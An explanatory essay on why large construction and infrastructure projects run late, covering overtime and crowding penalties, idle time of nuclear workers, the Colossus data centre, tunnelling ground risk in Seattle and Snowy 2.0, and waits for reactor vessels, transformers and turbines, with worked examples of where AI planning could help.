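The government could also have checked Phoenix partly against the old payroll system, by running the two side by side for several months and comparing every employee's pay. AI could have traced each difference to its cause and corrected the code. But Phoenix also automated work that pay advisers had done by hand, and the old program had nothing to copy for that work. People in 101 departments and agencies would have had to agree on what the new system should do.

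Engineers designing a large building can check some of their work automatically with clash detection, but they can't check most of it against a finished building that already works. Designers of future AP1000s that copy Vogtle Unit 4 can compare each drawing with an operating plant, but testing a plant is still much slower than testing software. Sumner's team ran tests on 135 builds of Bun in about a week, whereas Vogtle Unit 3 took 18 months to get from the start of hot functional testing to fuel loading.

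## How far can extra workers shorten a schedule?

Sumner had about 64 copies of Claude translating Bun at once. The manager of a late building project can also add workers, but those workers need floor space, tools and supervision. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, can also hold on a crowded building site, for physical reasons.

Schedule compression means finishing a project sooner than its normal plan allows. The most common methods are overtime, larger crews and extra shifts, according to a study from SMACNA, an association of American sheet-metal contractors. Managers can also overlap tasks that would normally follow one another, as they did on the Big Dig. All of these methods cost money. For example, a night shift needs its own supervisors and has to pick up work that the day shift left half done.

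### The price of a day

The critical path of our pump house ran through the delivery of the pump and took 60 days. The chain of tasks through the foundation and walls took 50 days. Suppose the supplier charges $2,000 for each day it cuts from the delivery time, the builders charge $500 for each day they cut from the work on the walls, and the site costs $2,200 a day in supervision, equipment hire and interest.

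Speeding up only the walls still gains nothing. Paying the supplier to speed up saves the owner a net $200 for each day cut, but only for the first ten days. Both chains then take 50 days, so cutting another day means shortening both, which costs $2,500 and saves only $2,200. The cheapest schedule is therefore 50 days. The owner can pay more to finish sooner, until the supplier and builders can't speed up any further.

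Managers of large projects also use the cheapest ways to save time first, and each day they save puts more chains of tasks on the critical path. At Vogtle, the company estimated that delay cost about $100 million a month. A lot of overtime could therefore pay for itself, but only if the crews working it were holding up completion.

### Overtime

Published estimates of what overtime does to productivity are mostly old and rough. In 1986, the NRC published a set of factors for estimating the labour needed to modify nuclear plants (Riordan, in *Labor Productivity Adjustment Factors*). The method adds up a penalty for each difficulty:

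hours needed = normal hours × (1 + sum of penalties)

A rushed job with heavy overtime during a reactor shutdown has a penalty of 0.3, meaning the same work takes 30 percent more hours. If a crew goes from 40 to 60 hours a week under that penalty, it does the work of about 46 normal hours. With the extra 20 hours paid at time and a half, the owner pays the equivalent of 70 hours at the regular rate. Output rises by 15 percent, while each unit of work costs about 50 percent more in labor.

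Riordan had no body of primary data to analyse. The factors began as values in the technical literature, which cost estimators then adjusted by judgement. The overtime penalty also covers the difficulty of managing a rushed job, and it doesn't change with the number of weeks worked, so it is a poor guide to a project that relies on overtime for years.

### When another worker adds nothing

Trade stacking means several crafts working in the same space at once and slowing one another. It often happens when several contractors add workers to catch up, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. The magazine cites University of Wisconsin–Madison research that found a construction worker needs at least 200 to 250 square feet (about 19 to 23 square metres) to be fully productive.

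A 15,000-square-foot floor suits 60 workers at 250 square feet each. Suppose every worker beyond 60 lowers everyone's productivity by one percentage point.

| Workers | Productivity of each | Total output, in uncrowded workers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 70 | 90% | 63 |
| 80 | 80% | 64 |
| 90 | 70% | 63 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 |

Adding an 81st worker does not increase output, and 100 workers get no more done than 60. A job that needs 1,800 worker-days of uncrowded work takes 60 workers 30 days and 80 workers about 28, so the owner saves about two days and pays for 25 percent more labour.

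The result depends heavily on our assumption about how fast productivity falls. Riordan gives a penalty of 0.2 for a congested area and 0.4 for a severely congested one, where crews have at most a third of the space they need and dense pipes or cables are in the way. Even with the 0.4 penalty, 100 workers would do the work of about 71. Our 100 workers have 60 percent of the space they need, so the real limit may be well above 80 workers.

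Better data would settle this, but Thomas, Riley and Sinha, in *Fundamental principles for avoiding congested work areas*, say that few data exist on how much productivity crews lose to congestion. Many of the existing estimates serve as evidence in disputes over money. *Preparing and Presenting Loss of Labor Productivity Claims* (Stynchcomb, Ibbs and Newland, 2020) explains that contractors use industry studies, among other methods, to claim compensation for slow work, and that the preferred method is a "measured mile", which compares the same kind of work in disrupted and undisrupted parts of one project. For instance, a bricklaying contractor could compare the blocks laid per hour in two such areas. But many contractors don't record the hours they spend on each part of the work, and some projects have no undisrupted area to compare.

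Crews share cranes as well as floor space. If a crane can move six loads an hour and each crew needs two, the crane can keep three crews busy, and a fourth only lengthens the queue. Inspectors, lifts and gates can limit crews in the same way. According to *AI's Hidden Bottleneck* (Callen, 2025), by the head of a company that sells delivery-planning software, a large data-centre site may receive 100 to 200 deliveries a day, and one blocked gate can stop progress.

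### What kept nuclear workers waiting?

Adding workers makes little sense if the existing ones spend most of their time waiting. Around 1980, the US Department of Energy sponsored a survey of more than 1,300 craft workers and foremen at eleven power plant projects and a nuclear processing facility. *Work Force Motivation and Productivity on Large Jobs* (Borcherding and Garner, 1981) reported that the average worker lost 23.1 hours a week to delays and spent another 5.7 redoing work. The breakdown below comes from *Factors Affecting Productivity in the United States Naval Construction Force* (Morton, 1997), a thesis that Borcherding supervised. The last column is a rough judgement.

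| Cause | Hours lost per week | Could a planner remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 6.3 | Mostly |
| Rework | 5.7 | Partly |
| Overcrowded work areas | 5.0 | Partly |
| Tools | 3.8 | Mostly |
| Coordination with other crews | 3.3 | Mostly |
| Inspection delays | 2.7 | Partly |
| Instructions | 2.1 | Mostly |

Together, these losses leave about 11 hours of a 40-hour week for new work. Riordan cites a similar figure for nuclear sites, roughly 20 minutes of direct work per hour. At that rate, two more minutes of direct work per hour would raise output by a tenth.

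A planner can get the right pipes, drawings and drills to crews when they need them, but only if the factory has shipped the pipes. Planning also doesn't prevent rework caused by bad welds, and a small room limits how many people can work at once, even if the crews take turns efficiently.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly different figures for eleven of the projects, with 24.1 hours lost to causes other than rework. It also reports that the mix of causes was similar at all eleven, although the total varied widely and the plants ranged from about 4 to 77 percent complete. That suggests the losses came more from how the industry organised its work than from bad luck at individual sites.

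The hours are workers' own estimates, though, and the categories can overlap. A fitter who waits for a valve in a crowded room might count the same hour twice. When Morton gave a modified version of the questionnaire to 61 US Navy construction workers, they reported losing 22.3 hours of a 45-hour week, even though their crews averaged about seven people. Either workers on small military projects also lose about half their time, or the questionnaire tends to produce high answers.

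Some sites have reduced these losses quickly. In December 1979, the Chocolate Bayou project, which Brown and Root was building for Conoco and Monsanto, was half finished, late and over budget. According to Morton, consultants found that about 150 workers an hour were leaving the tool rooms without the tools they wanted. Managers added a clerk to each tool room, put more saws around the site and changed how they bought tools. Within eight weeks, the share of failed requests fell from 47 percent to less than 10. The wider programme reportedly halved craft workers' delays in two months and saved $4 million at a cost of $250,000. Those figures may overstate the benefit, since they apparently come from the consultants' own report.

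Somebody asked the workers what was wrong, and managers acted on the answers. This didn't take brilliant analysis. AI could ask every crew every day and trace each missing tool, but a manager would still have to hire the clerk.

Workers have also kept making these complaints. ENR reported that in a 2006 survey of 1,996 craft workers, one reason people gave for standing around was the lack of a forklift to move plasterboard. In 2017, a union leader at Vogtle blamed idle time on incomplete work packets, misplaced materials and unavailable blueprints, and told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that other jobs didn't usually have these problems. If crews have been reporting the same faults for nearly forty years, many managers must either lack the means to fix them or have little reason to.

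### From saved hours to saved months

If a planner removed half of the losses marked "mostly" in the table and none of the others, each worker's productive time would rise by almost 8 hours a week, from about 11 hours to 19, an increase of roughly 70 percent.

The project wouldn't finish 70 percent faster. Forsyth and colleagues use a simple formula to turn labour hours into construction time:

construction time ÷ baseline time = 0.7 + 0.3 × (labour hours ÷ baseline hours)

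In this example, a well-run plant takes 72 months to build. If poor organisation means that crews need 1.7 times as many hours, the formula gives 1.21 times the duration, or about 87 months. Removing the waste would save 15 months, or 17 percent of the longer schedule. Much of the saved labour belongs to crews that weren't delaying completion, so saving it would lower the cost without bringing the opening date forward.

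The formula is only a rough guide, because it comes from modelling several reactor designs and not from watching a real site get better organised. In that modelling, 5.4 times as many labour hours went with 2.2 times the duration. If the idle crews are mostly on the critical path, a planner could shorten the schedule by far more than 17 percent.

### Colossus

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. The site started running in 2024 with about 100,000 graphics processors. Flamanville's builders took longer than that just to replace the brackets for a crane.

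But xAI moved into a disused Electrolux appliance factory, which already had walls, a roof, a floor and road access. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran turbines for about a year without an air permit on the grounds that they were temporary, a claim environmental groups disputed. The county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

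Large crews working around the clock must have helped, and so did the design. A data hall consists of thousands of similar racks, so many teams can work side by side, and technicians can replace a faulty server without breaking open a wall. But xAI probably saved more time by taking the longest tasks off the critical path. It used an existing factory instead of building a shell, and it ran turbines without waiting for a full grid connection or a permit. A planner could have suggested the factory and the turbines. But running the turbines without a permit was a decision about legal risk and whose air the exhaust would affect, and better planning would not have made that decision less contentious.

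The 122 days show how fast people can install standard equipment in an existing building when one owner makes the decisions and can pay for speed. They are therefore a poor estimate of how long it takes to build a data centre from bare ground.

### Sequencing, factories and robots

Better sequencing could reduce the crowding on our floor. If 60 people worked by day and the other 40 at night, they could do nearly the work of 100, minus whatever they lost to tiredness and handovers. Planning this takes a resource-loaded schedule, which Vogtle lacked. Ottesen's dissertation on trade stacking, *CPM Schedule Density*, says that most contractors choose not to make one, although the industry believes such schedules make stacking less likely. AI could build one for a whole megaproject and revise it every night. This may be the easiest gain from abundant AI planning, if crews report their progress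 honestly.

Forty of the workers could leave the crowded floor and assemble pipes and supports in a factory while the other 60 prepared the rooms. Designers would have to finish the drawings sooner, and the site would need cranes and clear routes for the larger pieces. A bad factory could also cause the same trouble as the one at Lake Charles.

Using robots goes beyond planning, but it could change more of the physical work. Robots don't tire, so the overtime penalty would mostly disappear. Small robots might also work where a person can't reach. But robots would still take up space and share the crane, and inspectors would need evidence that their welds were sound.

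Several waits would remain even if crews worked perfectly. Concrete has to gain strength before it can carry heavy loads. Welders build up a joint in a thick steam pipe layer by layer, and often have to heat the steel beforehand and let it cool slowly afterwards. If inspectors use radiation to look for cracks, everyone else has to leave the area. Owners can run some of these waits in parallel by opening more work areas, but they can't split a single weld among many welders.

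Testing comes last, when little other work is left to overlap with it. Even without Vogtle's troubles, a reactor typically needs six months between the start of hot functional testing and fuel loading. AI could prepare the procedures and interpret the readings within seconds, and good planning could prevent many of the faults that force a test to start again. But the plant still has to heat up, run and cool down. Some faults also appear only with time, so running thirty pumps for a day won't show how one behaves after a month.

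## What can be learned only by digging?

Engineers can't try out the ground along a tunnel before they dig, the way they can run a pump for a month before relying on it. Geologists map the surface and drill boreholes to bring up samples of soil and rock, then infer what lies between the holes. The International Tunnelling Association's *Strategy for Site Investigation of tunnelling projects* starts from the premise that nobody can define the ground in detail before building a tunnel. Unexpected ground is therefore the clearest example of delay caused by missing information, although people often blame the ground for problems that somebody already knew about.

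### How much do boreholes sample?

Suppose a tunnel is 10 kilometres long and 10 metres across, with a vertical borehole through its path every 100 metres. Each of the 100 boreholes brings up a core 6 centimetres wide.

rock in the tunnel's path = π × 5² × 10,000 ≈ 785,000 cubic metres

core taken from that rock = 100 × π × 0.03² × 10 ≈ 2.8 cubic metres

The geologists have seen about one part in 280,000 of the rock that the machine will cut.

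They know more than that fraction suggests, because neighbouring rock is often similar. A flat layer of clay several kilometres long would show up in dozens of cores. But a vertical band of crushed rock 5 metres wide, running straight across the tunnel, would fall between the boreholes about 95 percent of the time. If no measurement has reached the band and it leaves no trace at the surface, better analysis of the cores can estimate how likely such bands are in that kind of rock, but it can't locate this one.

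*Geotechnical risks on large civil engineering projects* (Hoek and Palmieri, 1998) describes a 25-kilometre tunnel about 300 metres under young mountains such as the Andes, where a fault or a change of rock is likely every 500 metres. Boreholes every 250 metres would total 30,000 metres, cost several million dollars and probably still miss some important features. Projections from the surface can also be badly wrong, as in one tunnel where the builders met about 3 kilometres more of an igneous rock body than geologists had projected.

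### Does more investigation reduce overruns?

The best-known evidence comes from the National Research Council's *Geotechnical Site Investigations for Underground Projects* (1984). Its committee picked 100 underground projects from the previous 20 years and compared what the owners had investigated with what went wrong. It could use only 87 of them, 84 tunnels and three shafts, because many records were lost, secret or tied up in court.

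The National Academies' *Literature Review*, which summarises later research, reports that claims came to 12 percent of construction costs. For the 36 projects with enough data, the engineers' estimates tended to be more reliable where owners had explored more, but the results were widely scattered. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the final chapter of the National Academies' 1984 study, the committee advised owners to raise spending on site investigation to an average of 3 percent of a project's estimated cost and to drill 1.5 metres of borehole per metre of tunnel. Estimates began to improve at about 0.6 metres, and the committee expected diminishing returns beyond 1.5.

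The committee said that the data didn't strictly verify all its judgements, and that it had mainly studied fairly shallow tunnels. The borehole rule provides far fewer vertical holes for deeper tunnels. For a 10-kilometre tunnel at a depth of 30 metres, 1.5 metres of borehole per metre of tunnel is enough for 500 vertical holes, one every 20 metres. At 300 metres, it is enough for only 50, one every 200 metres.

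Two underground railway projects in the National Academies' *Selected Case Studies* show how hard the benefit is to measure. Except for the investigation costs, the figures below cover only the mined parts of each project.

| | Porter Square station, near Boston | Section C-4, Washington Metro |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation before bidding | about $2 million | $98,150 |
| Engineers' estimate | $13.0 million | $18.2 million |
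| Winning bid | $21.0 million | $15.6 million |
| Extra payments for ground problems | $0 | $9.2 million |
| Final cost | $20.3 million | $25.0 million |

Porter Square cost 3 percent less than its winning bid, while C-4 cost 60 percent more. But Porter Square had the larger overrun relative to the engineers' estimate, at 56 percent compared with 37 percent for C-4.

Porter Square's owner had paid for a small pilot tunnel, which revealed two faults and two bands of igneous rock that the boreholes had missed. The committee still suspected that a cheaper investigation would have been enough. At C-4, much of the extra money went on steel ribs to hold up the rock. The contractor said the ground was too blocky for the planned rock bolts and sprayed concrete, and the owner replied that the contractor had never tried them. The committee thought conditions were probably no worse than the owner had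 predicted, so the $9.2 million isn't a reliable measure of what unknown ground cost.

A later British study of 58 transport projects, by Mott MacDonald and Soil Mechanics in 1994, separated the direct cost of bad ground from the cost of being surprised by it. Owners spent about 1 percent of the contract price on ground investigation. Ground problems directly added 3 percent, most of which the owners would have had to pay even if they had known about the ground in advance. Delay and disruption added another 5 percent, which the researchers thought was avoidable. On those figures, spending an extra 1 percent on investigation would pay for itself if it prevented a fifth of the disruption. But many projects with little investigation had only small overruns, perhaps because the ground was easy or the owners were lucky.

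Ground conditions cause much less trouble on ordinary roads and bridges. The National Academies' *Influence of Geotechnical Investigation and Subsurface Conditions on Claims, Change Orders* (2016) surveyed American transport agencies and found that ground conditions accounted for 7 percent of the cost of all claims, changes and overruns, though only 11 agencies supplied figures. An analysis of 300 large road contracts in Indiana found that changes caused by the ground amounted to 1.3 percent of estimated construction costs. So unexpected ground conditions can explain large overruns on some tunnels and dams, but probably not why big projects in general tend to overrun.

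### When is it worth looking?

Suppose a tunnel has a 10 percent chance of a stoppage that would cost $100 million. Spending $2 million on more boreholes would lower the chance to 6 percent.

expected saving = (10% − 6%) × $100 million = $4 million

The investigation is worth $2 million more than it costs. All of its value comes from changes the builders make in response to the results, such as choosing a different machine or strengthening the weak rock first.

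How much the boreholes save depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If the distribution of costs has a fat tail, the stoppage might cost $500 million, and the same boreholes would then save $20 million on average.

The investigation saves money but can delay the opening. If the stoppage would last two years, cutting its probability by 4 percentage points saves about one month on average. If the drilling takes three months and nothing else can proceed meanwhile, the expected opening is about two months later. Owners can avoid this delay by drilling while they wait for permits or finish the design.

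Crews can also discover good ground too late to benefit from it. The National Academies' *Geotechnical Site Investigations*, another chapter of the 1984 study, describes a contractor who expects bad ground and so rules out a tunnel boring machine. If the crews find a quarter of the way through that the ground is good, it is usually too late to get a machine, and they have to continue with the slower method.

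### Seattle's buried pipe

In Seattle, builders replaced an elevated motorway with the SR 99 tunnel, which is nearly two miles long. Their boring machine, Bertha, was 57 feet across, the largest in the world at the time. It started work on 30 July 2013 and stopped about four months later. The contractor, Seattle Tunnel Partners, had to lift the machine's 4-million-pound front end to the surface and replace cracked gears and broken seals (Associated Press, 2019). The repair delayed the project by about two years, and the tunnel opened in February 2019.

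The contractor blamed a steel pipe that Bertha had struck. The 8-inch pipe lined a test well that the state had sunk in 2002 to study groundwater. An independent disputes board found that the contract documents clearly identified the pipe but didn't indicate that it was steel, according to Equipment World's *WSDOT wins $57.2M suit over Bertha’s breakdowns during Alaskan Way Viaduct project*. One company in the partnership said the board had accepted the pipe as a "differing site condition", meaning that the ground differed from what the contract had led the builders to expect.

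The state argued that the contractor's mistakes had stalled the machine. In 2019, a jury found the contractor liable and awarded the state $57.2 million. After the state's Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in 2022, interest brought the total to about $77 million, according to WSDOT, the state transport department.

The verdict settled who had to pay, but it doesn't prove what broke the machine. On either account, unknown geology doesn't fully explain Bertha's trouble. The documents gave the pipe's position, so if the pipe did the damage, a planner who read them carefully could have asked what it was made of and had it removed. If the contractor's mistakes did the damage, the cause may have been poor reasoning or a weakness in the machine that showed up only in use.

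### Snowy 2.0

Snowy 2.0, a hydroelectric scheme in the mountains of New South Wales, has had more trouble with natural ground. It will store energy by pumping water through about 27 kilometres of tunnels to a higher reservoir and letting it run back through turbines. The Australian government put the cost at A$2 billion when it announced the scheme in 2017.

In 2022, a boring machine called Florence got stuck in soft, wet ground after digging only about 150 metres. In December, a hole opened at the surface above it. The machine made almost no progress for a year. In 2024, it stopped again because hard rock was gripping its shield.

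Snowy Hydro, the government-owned company building the scheme, raised the budget to A$12 billion in 2023. It blamed the soft ground, but also the pandemic, higher prices and a design that was immature when construction began. In October 2025, the company said A$12 billion wouldn't be enough and started a new estimate, which it expected to take about nine months. The scheme entered 2026 without a firm budget, although the company was still aiming to finish by December 2028.

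The start of a tunnel is usually shallow and easy to reach, so the soft ground that stopped the boring machine Florence was probably one of the cheaper problems to check for in advance. Geologists already knew about the Long Plain Fault, further along the route, but the company ordered an extra boring machine for that stretch only after construction was well under way. Builders who know a fault exists can't predict exactly how its rock will behave, but they do have a reason to choose a suitable machine before they start.

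This kind of failure seems to be common. The National Academies review describes a study of 37 cases in which ground engineering went wrong. The study found that the most frequent cause was a client or contractor not following a recommendation. In 15 cases, engineers had failed to explain the risks properly. Such problems come from faulty reasoning or incentives, and more boreholes wouldn't fix them.

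### Why owners may prefer not to look

American owners have no legal duty to investigate a site, but if they do, the courts may hold them responsible when the ground differs materially from what they reported. Drilling more holes makes surprises less likely but gives the contractor more statements to dispute. The 1984 study argued that owners should investigate thoroughly anyway and share everything, because bidders who know little about the ground choose slow, cautious methods and charge extra for the uncertainty.

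Owners may also have less reason to investigate the ground when contractors share the cost of a stoppage. In the earlier example, the boreholes cost $2 million and saved $4 million on average. If the contractor would bear half the cost of a stoppage, the owner's share of the saving is $2 million, which only covers the cost of the boreholes, so the owner has no financial reason to drill. *Cost Overruns in Tunnelling Projects* (Paraskevopoulou and Boutsis, 2020) cites a survey that found clients were aware of ground risks but unwilling to spend more on investigation.

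A geotechnical baseline report deals with part of this problem by stating in the contract what ground to expect. The contractor bears the cost of conditions no worse than the baseline, and the owner pays for anything worse. If the baseline is 200 large boulders and the machine hits 180, the contractor gets nothing extra, but if it hits 260, the owner pays for the additional 60. An owner who wants fewer claims can set the baseline at 300, though bidders will then raise their prices.

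The baseline can reduce arguments, but it doesn't make the ground easier to dig. It needs precise wording, as the pipe in Seattle showed. Tunnels and Tunnelling (2017) reports that the International Tunnelling Association wants clients to keep final responsibility for ground conditions under any form of contract.

### What could AI add?

AI could help most before anyone starts digging, by choosing where to drill. Suppose old maps, aerial photographs and a seismic survey, which uses vibrations to map buried rock, suggest a vertical fault somewhere in a 200-metre stretch of the tunnel. Two holes drilled at 45 degrees to a depth of 100 metres, placed end to end, would cross the fault wherever it lay. A hundred evenly spaced vertical holes along the whole tunnel would probably miss it.

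Geologists already work this way when they have the time and money. The 1984 committee recommended doing such surveys before the final boreholes, and the National Academies report found that small changes aimed at a specific problem seemed to work better than drilling more everywhere. AI could make such analysis routine and reconsider the drilling plan after every core. Someone would still have to bring a rig to each site, get permission to drill and wait for the core.

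AI could also learn from finished tunnels how far off predictions tend to be, but it would need records comparing the predicted ground with what crews found. The 1984 committee rarely saw such records, even from owners who built one tunnel after another. Many of the measurements are also biased. Paraskevopoulou and Boutsis note that laboratories need intact rock for strength tests, so the weakest rock tends to be missing from the results. An AI model trained on those tests could make wrong predictions with high confidence about the weakest rock, where accuracy matters most.

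Once a boring machine is running, software can look for warning signs in its speed and the force it needs. These readings describe rock the machine is already cutting, so predicting the next 10 metres still requires inference or a sensor that can detect what lies ahead.

Accuracy figures for such systems can mislead because dangerous ground is rare. If 10 of the 1,000 10-metre stretches in the 10-kilometre tunnel are dangerous, a system that never gives a warning is right 99 percent of the time but useless. Another system catches 9 of the 10 but also gives false alarms on 5 percent of the safe stretches. It is right only about 95 percent of the time, and about 50 of its 59 warnings are false.

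The second system could still be very valuable. If the crew stops for six hours after each warning to drill a test hole ahead of the machine, the 59 checks take about 15 days. If each dangerous stretch would otherwise stop the machine for a month, the nine correct warnings could save up to nine months, provided the crew can strengthen the ground quickly. The dangerous stretch that the system misses could still stop the machine, and by then the owners have bought one that may not suit the ground.

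## How long do scarce components hold a project up?

A tunnel boring machine is a long-lead component, a part that buyers must order far in advance because few suppliers can make it. Power stations and data centres need others, such as reactor vessels, large transformers and gas turbines. In 2026, some buyers expected to wait four years or more for a single transformer or turbine, but MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a whole power plant takes only about one to three years.

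A long wait for a scarce component delays a project only if the component arrives after crews are ready to install it. How much planning can help depends on how much of the wait is spent in the queue, in manufacturing and in qualification (the tests and approvals that show a component is fit for use).

### From ingot to reactor

A reactor pressure vessel is the steel cylinder that contains the nuclear fuel. Each of the two at Hinkley Point C is 13 metres long and weighs 500 tonnes. According to EDF Energy's *Work finishes on Hinkley Point C's first reactor* (2022), the first took 80,000 hours of work. Twenty people would need about two years to do that much.

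Manufacturers weld the vessel together from several forgings, which are pieces of steel shaped under a press. The steps below combine the accounts in the Japan Times' *Maker of largest ingots has market lock* (2008), which describes the Japan Steel Works (JSW) plant on Hokkaido, and Mizia's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Reactor Pressure Vessel Acquisition Strategy* (2008), which describes a Korean supplier.

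1. Workers melt scrap steel, fill five ladles with 120 tons each and pour them into a mould. This makes a 600-ton ingot 4.2 metres wide.
2. They press the ingot five times over three weeks with a force of 15,000 tons, reheating it in between. Pressing lines up the grain of the metal, which makes it uniformly strong.
3. They heat and cool the forging in stages to relieve stresses and improve its strength.
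4. They cut off a sample, heat it as if it had been through welding, and test it.
5. If the sample passes, they machine the forging to its final size.
6. Another workshop welds the forgings together.

Much of the steel cast for a reactor forging does not end up in the reactor. *Manufacturing of Large and Integral-Type Steel Forgings* (1986) describes a ring of up to 238 tons that required a 570-ton ingot.

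The three weeks of pressing are a small part of the total time. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which buys its forgings from other companies, aimed to cut the time it takes to make a vessel from three years to two, according to World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*.

Shipping is quick by comparison. The French company Framatome finished the vessel for Hinkley's first unit in December 2022 and delivered it in February 2023 (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*). The second vessel's last four miles by road took six hours (Dalton, 2026, *Second Reactor Pressure Vessel Arrives At Hinkley Point C From France*).

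Hinkley's first vessel then stayed in storage for 22 months, until crews installed it in December 2024. If Framatome had made it a year faster, it would only have spent longer in storage. So even one of the scarcest components in the world may not be on the critical path if the owner orders it early enough. (Storage has its own risks, as Vogtle's neglected warehouse showed.)

### How many plants can make one?

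In 2008, the JSW plant was the only one in the world that could make the central part of the largest reactor vessels in a single piece. It could supply about four reactors a year, when the industry hoped to start more than ten. Power companies paid deposits of $100 million to hold a place in the queue. One of them, UniStar, reserved forgings in 2006 for an American reactor it hoped to complete in 2015, but it never started construction.

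JSW tripled its capacity to twelve sets of forgings a year by early 2011, and other companies installed large presses too. The World Nuclear Association says the biggest reactors need, or are best made with, a press of about 14,000 tonnes and ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes. It lists six companies with a press and ingots in that range, three in China and one each in Japan, South Korea and Russia. Their listed capacities add up to about 37 sets a year, a generous estimate because the presses also make other products, such as turbine shafts.

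A Western utility that won't buy from China or Russia can choose from only two of the six presses, plus Framatome's smaller one at Le Creusot. Some parts have even fewer suppliers. In 2009, only JSW could make the lid of the AP1000's reactor vessel and three parts of its steam generators. When a part has only one supplier, a fire or failed inspection there can stop every project that uses the design.

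### Transformers, turbines and switchgear

Many more projects need large transformers, which raise or lower voltage. Buyers might wait two to four years for one, compared with months in 2020, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. One American factory quoted five years.

The table below shows how waits have changed. Switchgear is the equipment that routes electricity and cuts off faulty circuits.

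| Equipment | Around 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 7–14 months | more than 24 months; 36–48 for some |
| Gas turbines | – | about 3 years (Siemens Energy); slots in 2030–2032 (GE Vernova) |
| Switchgear | 6–9 months | booked through 2028 at some suppliers |

The transformer figures come from industry analyst Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026). They fit PwC analysts' estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units, reported in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026). The switchgear row is the least reliable. Its earlier figure comes from a market-research page, Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times*, and covers only medium-sized switchgear. The later figure comes from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

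*Power Transformer Lead Times Hit Record Highs* (Garrett, 2026) gives an average lead time of 128 weeks for power transformers, but that figure may be out of date. The law firm Foley & Lardner traces it to a survey from the second quarter of 2025.

Gas turbine manufacturers publish their order books. GE Vernova (2025) reported 55 gigawatts (GW) under contract in mid-2025 and 62 GW three months later. Jaffe (2026) reported in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* that the total had reached 116 GW by August 2026. In the latest quarter, the company shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for 20 GW. It could make about 20 GW a year, so the 116 GW was nearly six years' work. However, some of these contracts only reserve a production slot, and those buyers may never place a full order.

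### Why don't high prices end the shortage?

Transformer prices rose 77 percent between 2019 and 2026, according to Garrett. Higher prices should lead some buyers to give up and manufacturers to make more.

Siemens Energy's chief executive said that data-centre demand had led customers with other uses for turbines to postpone their decisions. But a company with a nearly finished data centre will pay a very high price for the last missing part. *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026) reports a Bechtel executive's estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre earns $29 million a day. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, a month's delay would cost about $87 million in revenue, far more than the price of a typical large transformer.

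Supply responds slowly because factories take years to build. The German company Saarschmiede took two years to build a 12,000-tonne press, which World Nuclear News' *New press for nuclear market* described as fast. Sheffield Forgemasters in Britain spent two years arranging funding for a larger press and expected to supply vessels within three years of installing it, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear press confirmed for Sheffield Forgemasters*. A new government cancelled the loan for the press a few months later.

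Manufacturers also have reason to hesitate before adding capacity, because demand can collapse. After Germany's government pledged in 1998 to phase out nuclear power, JSW's orders collapsed and the company made no profit for three years. It expanded anyway in the late 2000s, but after the Fukushima accident it expected orders to fill only 70 percent of the new capacity.

Suppose a new factory costs $300 million and earns $60 million a year while demand is high. It needs five years to pay for itself, so if the boom ends after three, the owner is still $120 million short. The manufacturer takes less risk by leaving customers in a queue, especially when they pay deposits. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual capacity to 30 GW by 2030, but in August 2026 an analyst thought this would depend on firmer orders. The company later said it would have about 80 percent of the equipment installed by the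 end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*.

A new factory may then run short of its own supplies. Large transformers have cores made of a special steel, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American company that produces it. Transformer makers can import the steel, but a second American source would need another steel plant.

### Approving a second source

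A buyer who finds another supplier still has to show that its parts are good enough. For nuclear parts, this can take longer than the pressing, heat treatment and machining combined.

Mizia's report covers an experimental reactor that would run hotter than existing ones. Its designers considered stronger steels that the American engineering code did not yet allow for that use. Engineers thought approval for a steel already in the code would take about a year if someone pushed for it and two years otherwise, partly because the code committees met only four times a year. A completely new steel would take two to three years. More frequent meetings could shorten some of this wait, but the steels would still need testing at high temperature. The report recommended ordering the vessel's parts at least ten years before construction.

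Established suppliers can lose their approval too. After inspectors found the faulty vessel steel at Flamanville, the forge at Le Creusot stopped work in December 2015, though its press remained in place. New Equipment Digest's *Forging Begins for New Nuclear Reactor Parts* reports that Framatome later started a series of 16 new forgings there only after the French regulator had accepted its manufacturing process.

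### A 40-month wait

Suppose a data centre's owner orders a large transformer on the day the project is approved. The factory has 280 orders ahead of this one and completes 10 a month.

queue = orders ahead ÷ output per month = 280 ÷ 10 = 28 months

Building the transformer takes another 9 months, and testing, approval and shipping take 3, so it arrives after 40 months. The rest of the site is ready after 24 months. The table below shows how long it would stand idle under different plans.

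| Plan | Transformer arrives | Site stands idle |
|---|---|---|
| Order at approval | month 40 | 16 months |
| Build and test a quarter faster | month 37 | 13 months |
| Raise factory output by half from month 18 | about month 37 | about 13 months |
| Order 10 months before approval | month 30 | 6 months |
| Redesign around two smaller transformers | month 23 | 0 |

Working a quarter faster on this transformer saves only three months because most of the wait is spent in the queue. New capacity also comes late for this buyer, after 18 months, when the factory has already completed 180 of the orders ahead. The other 100 take nearly seven more months at 15 a month. A buyer who joins the queue in month 18 benefits much more from the new capacity.

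An owner can reserve a slot at the transformer factory early and finish the design while waiting, because the factory doesn't need final drawings until it starts work on the transformer. But if the project then fails to win approval, the owner may lose the deposit.

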